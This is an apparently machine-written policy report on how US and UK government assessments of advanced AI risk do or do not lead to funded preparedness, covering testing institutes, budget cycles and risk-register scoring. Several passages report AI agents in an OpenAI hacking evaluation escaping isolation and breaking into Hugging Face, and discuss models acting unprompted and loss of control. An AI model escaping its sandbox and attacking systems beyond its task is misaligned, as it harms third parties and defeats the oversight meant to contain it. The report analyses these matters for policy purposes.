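# How government assessments of advanced AI risk lead, or fail to lead, to funded preparedness and oversight

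## How an official warning becomes a programme with money

Governments have begun to publish regular assessments that name advanced artificial intelligence as a serious risk to security and public safety. These assessments come with no staff or money, and usually nobody has a legal duty to act on them. Getting from a warning to a working programme takes seven steps: assess the danger, communicate the finding, assign an owner, authorise a programme, appropriate the money, spend it, and audit the result. Different people control each step, and any of them can drop the finding, often without deciding to.

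### What the finding is, and what can answer it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. To test whether a model can break into computer networks without human help, testers give it a mock company network to attack and record how far it gets. A threat assessment is a judgement about who or what might attack: which criminals or hostile states could get hold of the model and would want to use it, and whether the model might attack networks that nobody told it to attack. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a damaging attack is over some period and how bad it would be, for example for a hospital system, with the uncertainty stated.

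A legislator who treats an evaluation as a risk assessment can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often give US government testers a model with its safeguards weakened or removed. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect much more ability than an ordinary customer could get out of the model. A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that evaluations may miss the limits of a model's abilities, and rules out using them to declare any system "safe". The methods are also new. NIST, the US standards agency, published its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* only in November 2026. The draft covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains by using a model,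 and is open for comment until 22 February.

A government can respond to the finding with mitigation, preparedness or oversight, which differ in cost and in who carries them out. Mitigation makes the attack less likely or less harmful. The developer can restrict who uses the model, and network owners can repair the flaws it could exploit. Preparedness covers what must be in place before an attack succeeds, such as offline backups, a properly equipped response team, and an exercise in which the hospital runs for a day without its computers. Oversight is the power to inspect and correct, which could let a regulator demand the developer's test results and a legislature ask the regulator what it did with them. A government can make companies pay for much of the mitigation, but preparedness for public services mostly needs public money, so it depends most heavily on the later steps of the chain.

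### The two testing institutes

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the evaluating. The government formed it from the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The government said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and announces a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute's website describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its GOV.UK entry places it in the Cabinet Office.

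AISI's American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023, under an executive order from President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and in autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI, to keep the shorter name, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical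 weapons, with a budget that is a fraction of AISI's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its tasks assessing foreign models and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

A real case like the example above occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when agents that should have been isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it published a technical report in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month.

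### From the finding to an owner

| Step | Who acts in the United States | Who acts in the United Kingdom | How the finding can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | CAISI, intelligence agencies, outside experts | AISI, intelligence agencies, Cabinet Office analysts | Testers cannot get the model, or their test misses the ability |
| Communicate | Agency heads, White House staff, congressional committees | Officials, ministers, select committees | The report stays secret, or goes to people who control no budget |
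| Assign an owner | The President and department heads | The Prime Minister, Cabinet Office and a lead department | Several offices want the decision and none takes on the work |
| Authorise | Congress, through its policy committees | Ministers, or Parliament where the programme needs an Act | The bill never reaches a vote |
| Appropriate | The President proposes; Congress decides | The Treasury sets budgets; the House of Commons approves them | The request leaves the item out, or last year's budget simply continues |
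| Spend | The agency | The department | The agency cannot hire, or managers put other work first |
| Audit | Government Accountability Office, inspectors general | National Audit Office, Public Accounts Committee | Auditors check the accounts and never ask whether the danger fell |

A finding can fail to prompt action before anyone discusses money. Officials can withhold it, as when the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, at least for a time. They can also receive it without having settled who should act on it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes this happening with Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models on which the administration imposed export controls. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly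 briefed on what it could do. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, formally made the decision. By Transformer's account, however, the outcome came from a struggle among the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders, and the tests had little influence on it.

The administration has since tried to bring the testers closer to the decision-makers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, and quotes a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that political staff might alter or mute the findings, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring the centre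 more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right, since officials with the power to make someone responsible for acting on a warning can also choose to ignore it.

### The American budget

In American law, authorising a programme and funding it are separate steps. An authorisation creates a programme or gives an agency a task, and may name a sum. An appropriation lets the agency commit Treasury funds. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, stresses that an authorisation provides no funding by itself and that Congress need not fund everything it authorises. If the authorising law names a sum, that sum is a ceiling on the appropriation under the rules of both chambers.

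Four bills that House Republicans introduced in November 2026 are at the authorising step. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that they include proposals for a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-driven ones, and a pilot scheme to recruit AI specialists. Both would sit in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and would be a natural agency to handle the example that opens this section. Even if all four bills became law, CISA would still need an appropriation to fund them.

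Congress can also fund a programme that no current law authorises. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains that such an appropriation effectively carries its own authorisation. CAISI is in a similar position, because Congress funds it each year though no statute sets out its particular duties. The funding keeps the testers at work, but a later administration could drop or redirect them without repealing anything. In June 2026, an attempt to write a much larger sum for CAISI into a bill failed on procedure. Transformer reports that a House rule bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

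The yearly budget cycle starts with the President's request, due on the first Monday in February. Agencies follow it with detailed justifications. A warning that the White House leaves out of the request starts at a disadvantage. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut CISA by $385 million and about 867 posts. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that senators asked the nominee for director whether he would seek more resources, given how AI was helping attackers, and that he declined to commit before studying the gaps. The administration argues that a smaller CISA would concentrate on protecting networks, so the cut does not prove that it ignored the threat. But anyone who wants more money to counter the threat has to persuade Congress to exceed the President's request.

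Congress does not have to follow those figures. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers turned down a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees make the decisions, and each splits the work among 12 subcommittees with their own spending limits. This makes it awkward to fund a response to a warning about AI attacks on networks. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, CISA to Homeland Security and the national laboratories to Energy, so their budgets go through three different subcommittees. CAISI's money comes under the same limit as the Justice Department's, and no single subcommittee reviews the whole response.

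An appropriation usually gives each account a lump sum. The committees write reports to accompany the bills, explaining how they want agencies to spend the money. These reports are not law unless the act incorporates them, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to heed them. An agency's only instruction to spend part of its lump sum on AI may therefore be a sentence in a committee report.

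Congress seldom passes its regular appropriations bills on time. When Saturno and Lynch wrote, it had passed all of them before the start of the fiscal year only four times since fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, which usually holds spending at the previous year's rate and bars agencies from starting anything new. Legislators can write in exceptions, known as "anomalies", but someone has to request one and get it approved. In November 2026 the Energy Department was operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a continuing resolution that ran until 11 December. Such a resolution is a nuisance for an established programme, but a programme that exists only as a recommendation gets nothing without an anomaly, because it had no spending the previous year to continue.

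Agencies can do little to correct for this themselves. In general, they may not spend more or less than Congress gave them, or use the money for another purpose. Congress can provide money faster through a supplemental appropriation, which makes funds available as soon as it becomes law. But it normally does this for urgent and unforeseen needs, such as natural disasters and military operations, so the funds tend to arrive after the harm has occurred.

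### The British budget

In Britain, the main negotiation over money takes place within the government, at a Spending Review, where the Treasury negotiates limits with each department for several years at once. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Each year the government then presents the House of Commons with Estimates, which set out how much each department wants to spend and on what. Once the Commons approves them, Parliament passes an Act to release the money. The government adjusts the totals later in the year through Supplementary Estimates.

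MPs cannot increase an Estimate, because only ministers may propose spending, and they almost never vote to reduce one. An MP alarmed by an AI assessment can question ministers and publish a critical committee report, but cannot propose an amendment to add money, as a member of Congress can. The department has usually made the decision that matters earlier, when it chose whether to include the item in its bid to the Treasury, and outsiders rarely see those bids.

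The same concentration of power lets a willing minister move fast. Ministers set up AISI without waiting for an Act of Parliament, although under a convention dating from 1932 they should seek specific legislation for any significant service that is meant to last. If a new danger appears halfway through a Spending Review period, the department can move money from other work, ask the Treasury for money from its reserve, or, failing that, wait for the next review. Multi-year budgets protect programmes that are already funded but make it harder to fund new ones.

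### Why AI fits this process badly

These calendars would slow the response to any new danger, but AI changes faster than most. If a finding reaches the White House in December 2026, the earliest request that could include it goes to Congress in February 2027, for a fiscal year that begins in October 2027. A continuing resolution could push the start of new work into 2028. NIST records that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A programme designed around evidence from one summer may therefore begin work after several newer models have been released. Responders face the same problem on a scale of minutes. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that experts at a NIST workshop warned automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react.

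AI also has no record of past catastrophes. An official who asks for flood defences can point to earlier floods and what they cost. The case for AI preparedness rests instead on capability evaluations, smaller incidents and expert judgement, all of which a sceptical budget official can dispute. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can attack a real company during a test, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he expected legislation to come in bursts, after "some scary thing happens". If he is right, legislators would be persuaded by the kind of event that preparedness is supposed to prevent.

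Governments also depend on developers for evidence. American car-safety officials buy cars, crash them into walls and publish the results, but a government cannot buy and test an unreleased model in that way. In 2023 the UK government complained that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. Access has since improved. Edwards reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But CAISI still gets those models through voluntary agreements, so a developer could keep its model out of the assessment by not signing one.

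## Standing assessments: who must assess, how often and for whom

Few legislators will read a capability evaluation. They are more likely to learn about the risks of advanced AI from a broader document that covers many threats or summarizes many tests. Some of these documents are standing assessments, which a law or rule requires officials to repeat, and others are one-off reviews that a president or minister ordered. Before the analysts start either kind, someone decides its legal basis, how often to repeat it, how far ahead it should look, how independent its authors will be, who will receive it, and whether anyone has to respond to it.

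| Assessment | Legal basis | Interval | Looks ahead | Who writes it | Who receives it | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US global catastrophic risk report | Act of Congress, 2022 | Within a year, then every ten years | 30 years | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of the federal disaster agency | Four congressional committees, neither Appropriations Committee among them | No |
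| US Annual Threat Assessment | Act of Congress, 2020 | Yearly | Mostly the near term | Director of National Intelligence | Congress and the public | No, though committees usually hold hearings |
| Super Intelligence Force report | Presidential announcement and a charter | Once, within 120 days | No period announced | Senior officials, with some outsiders | The President | No |
| President's science council report | Request from the force | Once, no date announced | No period announced | Advisers whom the President appoints | The force | No |
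| UK National Security Risk Assessment and public register | Government policy | Rolling updates | Two years for attacks, five for other risks | Cabinet Office and lead departments | Ministers, officials and emergency responders; the public gets the register | Lead departments should plan, but owe no public reply |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | About yearly | No single period | Independent experts | Governments and the public | No |

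None of the six obliges a government to pay for anything, or to explain why it won't.

### What Congress required in 2022

On paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the most ambitious of these. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of that year's defence authorisation act, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* part. Because the defence act was an authorisation, it required the assessment but did not fund it.

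The Act does not name AI among its examples of catastrophic threats. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The last phrase is broad enough to cover both a criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals and a model that attacks them unprompted. But the threshold is high. A global catastrophic risk is one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation across the world, and an existential risk is one that could end in human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in was nowhere near that threshold, though it would be evidence for an assessment of such risks.

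The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the risk assessment, which is well specified. Their report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must do the same for the most worrying individual threats, where feasible and credible, and describe the uncertainties. It must also list every potential threat, however unlikely, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years.

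The Act is much weaker on what should happen after an assessment. Two clauses could lead to funding, but both concern better assessment. One requires the Secretary to explain what limits the department's ability to assess the risk, and how more research, resources, programmes or authorities could overcome those limits. The other requires recommendations for legislation, where appropriate, "to support the evaluation and assessment" of the risk. The Secretary could therefore comply fully with the section and ask Congress for more analysts without proposing any action to address the danger they had found.

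The report goes to four committees: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and Armed Services in the Senate, and Armed Services and Transportation and Infrastructure in the House. The Transportation committee is included because it oversees FEMA. All four write policy legislation. The report doesn't go to either chamber's Appropriations Committee or, oddly, to the House Homeland Security Committee. Appropriators, who set spending limits, can presumably get a copy, but they will see the report only if they ask for it or a colleague passes it on.

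### An annex and an exercise, but no price

The later sections come closer to preparedness. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must add to each federal interagency operational plan an annex with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that infrastructure is offline or destroyed, that state and local governments are just as badly affected, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. The affected sectors may include health care, so the strategy could easily include a plan for hospitals that have lost their computers. FEMA must then lead a national exercise to test the strategy. The Secretary must also recommend to Congress how to close the gaps in readiness and what further powers agencies should have.

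These recommendations go beyond better assessment, so the Act has more substance than its reporting section suggests. But none of these provisions requires a cost estimate. Congress could learn that hospitals cannot run for a week without their networks, and that someone should buy them offline backups, but not what the backups would cost. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and help produce the assessments and reports, so the Secretary cannot use it to make another department buy anything.

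An earlier version of the law would have required at least one budget figure. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill that a Senate committee reported out on 13 December 2022, gave the assessment to the President, with support from a committee drawn from across the government. Within 180 days of submitting the assessment, the President would have had to report on whether the government could keep its essential functions going through a global catastrophe, and include a budget proposal for the programmes needed to do so. The proposal would have covered only the continuity of government, which is a small part of preparedness and does not include, for example, backup systems for hospitals. The enacted text does not require budget officials to attach a figure to any finding.

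Congress also left out other parts of the bill, including a review of how well early-warning and detection systems work and a requirement to submit the assessment in unclassified form. It shortened the forecast of rising or falling risk from 30 years to ten. That may be an improvement, since few people would trust a 30-year forecast about a technology that changes every few months.

The officials whom the department must consult include the Commerce under secretary who runs NIST, and therefore CAISI, so the government's model testers have a route into the assessment. The Director of National Intelligence was on the committee in the bill but is not named in the law. Neither version names the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the President's budget request. The department may invite the Director or the budget office, but the Act doesn't require it to.

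### Whether the department met its duties

The first report was due on 23 December 2023. RAND, a research organisation, prepared an assessment of AI and five other threats for the department in response to the Act, and published it in October 2024. The publication date doesn't show whether the department met its deadline, because its duty was to submit a report to the four committees, which it could have done before publication.

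The other duties are even harder to check, because Congress set no date for the annex. The exercise must take place within a year of the annex, and the report on the exercise must reach Congress within a year after that. If the department never added the annex, neither deadline would ever arrive. The Secretary's recommendations have no separate deadline and may go into that final report. The Senate bill, as introduced, was much stricter. It gave the President a year to write the strategy and 90 more days to issue an implementation plan, and it required a public version of the strategy. Without such a requirement, the department could write the annex and not publish it, so a legislator would have to ask the department whether it exists.

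### The intelligence agencies' yearly warning

Legislators can use the Annual Threat Assessment to learn which hostile states are using AI this year, whereas a report published once a decade is little use for that purpose. Congress made the assessment a legal requirement in the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The Director of National Intelligence submits an unclassified version each year, most recently in 2026, and usually answers questions about it in public before the intelligence committees.

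Because the assessment is yearly, anyone can compare its warnings with the same year's budget, as some critics have done. Its near-term focus also makes it easier to check afterwards whether the analysts were right. But it is strictly a threat assessment, concerned with foreign states, terrorists and criminals. American intelligence analysts by convention leave policy to others, so they don't recommend a response or estimate what it would cost.

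That convention protects the analysts from pressure to support a minister's favourite programme, but it also leaves a gap for AI. An assessment organised around adversaries can describe how an enemy might exploit a model, yet it has no natural place for a model that does harm without an enemy directing it. No foreign power or criminal was behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example.

### Two reports for the White House

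President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. They answer to the President and his chief of staff, according to The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*.

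*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day clock, which runs out on 12 February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI, review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Under that wording, the force could suggest that CISA move staff to AI attacks, but a proposal to give a regulator new power over developers' test results would seem to be outside its remit. Officials also told the Journal that the force would leave risk management mainly to industry.

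The President's budget request is due on 1 February, 11 days before the report, so the findings could come too late to affect it. They might still be included, because members of the force could brief budget officials early and presidents often send their requests late, but somebody would have to arrange it. Otherwise, the findings would have to wait a year for the next regular request.

The force is better placed than the Department of Homeland Security in one respect: if a finding convinced its members, they could make someone responsible for acting on it. They include the Vice President, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. The last two also took part in the struggle over Mythos and Fable.

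They are not impartial. Trump gave the force the job of keeping America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a respectable view, and an assessment that ignored foreign competition would be incomplete. But it means the force will probably count any slowing of American development as a danger in itself. Clayton also heads the intelligence community that writes the Annual Threat Assessment, so two of the federal government's main statements on AI risk in early 2027 may come from the same office.

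The force has other work in the same 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", the tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the members discussed how to encourage critical sectors, which include banks, energy firms and emergency services, to report AI-powered attacks. If companies used such a system, it could give later assessors a record of past events, which is what they most lack, but a one-off report due in February will come too early to benefit much.

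At its first meeting, the task force also commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This brief is narrower than the task force's own and leaves more room to consider whether developers might lose control of a model. According to the White House account of the meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules. Trump's order of 29 September did call for draft legislation within 60 days, but only to define "Super Intelligence" in law and adjust existing statutes to match, The Tribune reports.

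The council's independence is limited, although it looks like the more independent of the two bodies because it brings in people from outside government. Trump established the present council by executive order and appointed its members, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page. One of its co-chairs, the venture capitalist David Sacks, is also an outside participant in the force that commissioned the report. The report will also need evidence about unreleased models, and the natural source is CAISI. In November the Associated Press found the testing centre without a permanent leader, after one director lasted days and his successor a few months.

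Neither report appears to have been published by early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January. Both deadlines fall before the force's report is due. It is reasonable to fix an obvious weakness without waiting for a report, but the official assessment will have little chance to shape those first standards.

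### An owner from the start

Britain assigns the risk to a department before assessing it. The Cabinet Office runs the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026. No Act of Parliament requires the national assessment, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies, such as councils, police forces and hospitals, to assess the risk of emergencies in their areas. They draw on the national document when they do.

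For each risk, a lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version of the event that is still plausible enough to plan for. Officials judge how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do, and experts from inside and outside government challenge their judgments. The Cabinet Office then compares the results across all risks. Officials look two years ahead for malicious attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards.

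This arrangement deals with a problem that the American Act leaves open. The department that describes a pandemic or a cyberattack must also plan for it, so several offices cannot each wait for another to act on the finding. But this also gives the department a reason to understate the risk, because a severe rating creates a large planning job that the Treasury may not fund. Outside experts can challenge a complacent scenario only if they see it.

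The short horizon suits emergency planners, who need to know what they might face before the next round of budgets, but it works badly for a danger that grows over time. If experts thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely in the next five years and much more likely in the five after that, the register would show a low likelihood throughout the period when a government could still build something cheaply. The American 30-year estimate would capture such a risk, but it might be too vague for planners to decide what to buy.

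No one has to respond publicly to the register. When a committee of MPs publishes a report, the government normally replies within two months, accepting or rejecting each recommendation, but the register contains no recommendations for ministers to accept or reject. An MP who suspects that a department has left a listed risk unfunded must ask questions to find out.

### Scientists without a client

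Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report since then, and its second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. That edition has more than 100 expert authors and an advisory panel that includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

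The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has writers who are further from any one government than those of the other five assessments, but it still relies on public institutions. Its credits list a secretariat with staff from Britain's AISI and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Secretariat staff organise the work and do not necessarily influence the conclusions. But Britain also pays people to keep the project going, and a future British government could stop paying them.

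The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps keep nominees from so many countries involved, since China, the European Union and Britain would be unlikely to agree on a regulator. But it also lets a finance ministry accept every finding and conclude that the matter is someone else's responsibility. The United States backed the first edition and declined to back the second. Although the findings were never binding, the loss of US backing makes it harder for an American official to cite them in a budget argument as something the government already accepts.

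### How long an assessment stays useful

If a measured capability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. Between December 2023, when the first American catastrophic risk report was due, and December 2026, it would grow by a factor of 512. Over the ten years between reports, it would grow by a factor of about 1.07 billion.

This calculation shows only how much could change before the law requires another assessment. It is not a forecast, because trends slow down and this one would soon produce absurd results. If the measure were the length of a task that a model can complete, starting from one hour, it would exceed 120,000 years by the time of the next report. Danger also doesn't rise in step with test scores. An attacker whose model can already break into a hospital gains little from one that is twice as good, while a small improvement just below that level could matter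 a great deal.

There are good reasons for a slow cycle. Congress chose ten years for a report that covers supervolcanoes and asteroids as well as emerging technologies, and the chance of a supervolcanic eruption next year is about the same as it was last year. Reassessing that risk every year would take scarce experts away from other work and produce the same answer. Careful work on AI takes time too. The 2026 international report was planned from February to July 2025 and published more than six months later. The American Act requires consultation with officials across most of the federal government and with experts on every kind of threat it names, which nobody could do well in 120 days.

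Assessing risk more often can also make the assessments worse. A team that reports every few months will be tempted to raise its estimate after each alarming incident and lower it after a quiet spell, and readers may stop paying attention to the changes. Public programmes also change slowly. A hospital cannot redesign its backups whenever a laboratory releases a model, and a Treasury that sets budgets for several years wants estimates that will hold for the whole budget period.

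These reasons justify slow study better for some questions than for others. How a network outage affects a hospital's patients depends mostly on the hospital, so a thorough study might stay useful for most of a decade. How easily someone could cause the outage depends partly on which AI models are available, so an assessment of that may be out of date within months. An assessor can keep the first study and revise only the second assessment. Britain's rolling updates make this possible, and Bengio's team did something similar in autumn 2025 by issuing two short "key updates" between full editions.

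The American Act would allow the same approach. On a natural reading, the Secretary may wait no more than ten years, and nothing in the text forbids an earlier report. Each report must also propose ways to assess the risk "on an ongoing basis in future years". The department could therefore revise its AI estimates every autumn, before the White House settles the budget request, without a new law. It would need staff for this, and the Act provides no money for them.

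## Scoring a risk that has no record

Officials need a way to estimate AI risk before they can revise the estimate every autumn. Britain publishes its method and uses the same scales for floods, strikes and terrorist attacks, so outsiders can follow how officials try to apply them to AI. The American attempt relied more on the judgement of outside researchers. Neither government has published a probability of an AI catastrophe that budget officials could use.

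### From a scenario to a square on the grid

In the hospital network example, the lead department has to decide which versions of the attack are too extreme to include in its reasonable worst-case scenario. It can check river flood scenarios against past floods, but AI has no such record, so the department has to take a side in the argument over AI risk before it has scored anything. An official who finds it far-fetched that a model would attack hospitals unprompted will discard that version, and nobody will then estimate its likelihood.

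Under the method in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials next estimate likelihood. For an accident or natural hazard, they use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the worst-case scenario will occur at least once in five years. For an attack, they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three judgements into one percentage chance over two years. In both cases, they then convert the percentage into a score.

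| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Wording that intelligence analysts use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

Each likelihood boundary is five times the one below it, so officials can plot fairly common and very rare events on the same grid. This makes the scores less precise. The wording is even vaguer, since "remote chance" covers everything from one in 20 down to less than one in 500.

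The length of the assessment period can also change the score. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year. The chance is about 0.5% over five years, which scores 2, but just under 0.2% over two years, which scores 1. The same danger would therefore score higher as an accident, assessed over five years, than as an attack, assessed over two. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems without instructions is hard to put in either category, because the hospital would experience an attack that no person intended.

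Capability tests and a survey of the hospital's defences would help officials with two of the three judgements they make about an attack, but the third, intent, is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists control alongside capability and intent in its chapter on AI as a source of threat, which at least allows for a model that nobody is directing. British officials could similarly replace intent with the model's tendency to take actions that nobody asked for.

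After estimating likelihood, officials judge how bad the scenario would be in seven respects, including deaths, lost services and economic damage. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from the 2023 edition, has them score each from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The most severe consequences drive the overall impact score. In 2023, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, a "minor" event could cause millions of pounds of damage and kill between one and eight people, while a "catastrophic" one would cost tens of billions and kill more than 1,000. Because the top category has no upper limit, an event that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million. This makes the scale unhelpful to people who worry mainly about AI causing deaths in the millions.

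The two scores place the risk in one square of a 25-square grid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the scores for several entries that officials added in July 2026. They judged cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems to be 5–25% likely and "moderate" in impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. For a widespread digital outage, they gave a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The officials were candid about their uncertainty, but these ranges cover nine of the 25 squares.

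### Where AI sits in the British register

The UK's 2026 National Risk Register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) divides risks into acute ones, distinct events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. AI is a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials also consider that it makes acute risks worse. For example, it can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. At every update, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how AI and the other chronic risks affect those risks.

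The risk of a criminal using a model to attack a hospital fits easily into the register, which already has an entry for cyberattacks on health and social care. Officials can raise its likelihood score as models improve.

The UK government gives chronic risks no likelihood score and no square on the risk grid. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science argue that probabilities work less well for dangers that last a long time and affect many systems at once. They instead describe 26 such risks, with evidence, weak points, possible futures and links to other dangers for each. The AI entry covers biased decisions, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race, and it connects AI to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It doesn't mention loss of control, where an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and people may struggle to regain it.

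In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include such scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment but said the technology department's own AI risk register already included them. When the new national register came out in July, loss of control was not among the significant risks in the guide or the new risks officials named in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

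The lack of a record doesn't fully explain this. Officials put a nuclear miscalculation between other countries on the 2026 grid, and they scored "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, as catastrophic and 5–25% likely. A better explanation may be that emergency planners want a scenario they can do something about. A local council can't plan for an AI system wiping out humanity, but if one shuts down a hospital's computers, the council can use the same plan as for any other cyberattack.

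The government makes a similar argument for the whole register. It plans for consequences common to many risks, such as mass casualties or the loss of a critical service, and builds general capabilities to deal with them whatever the cause. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week can do so whether a criminal, a storm or an AI agent took down its network. This is sensible, and it means Britain can be partly prepared for an AI emergency without naming one.

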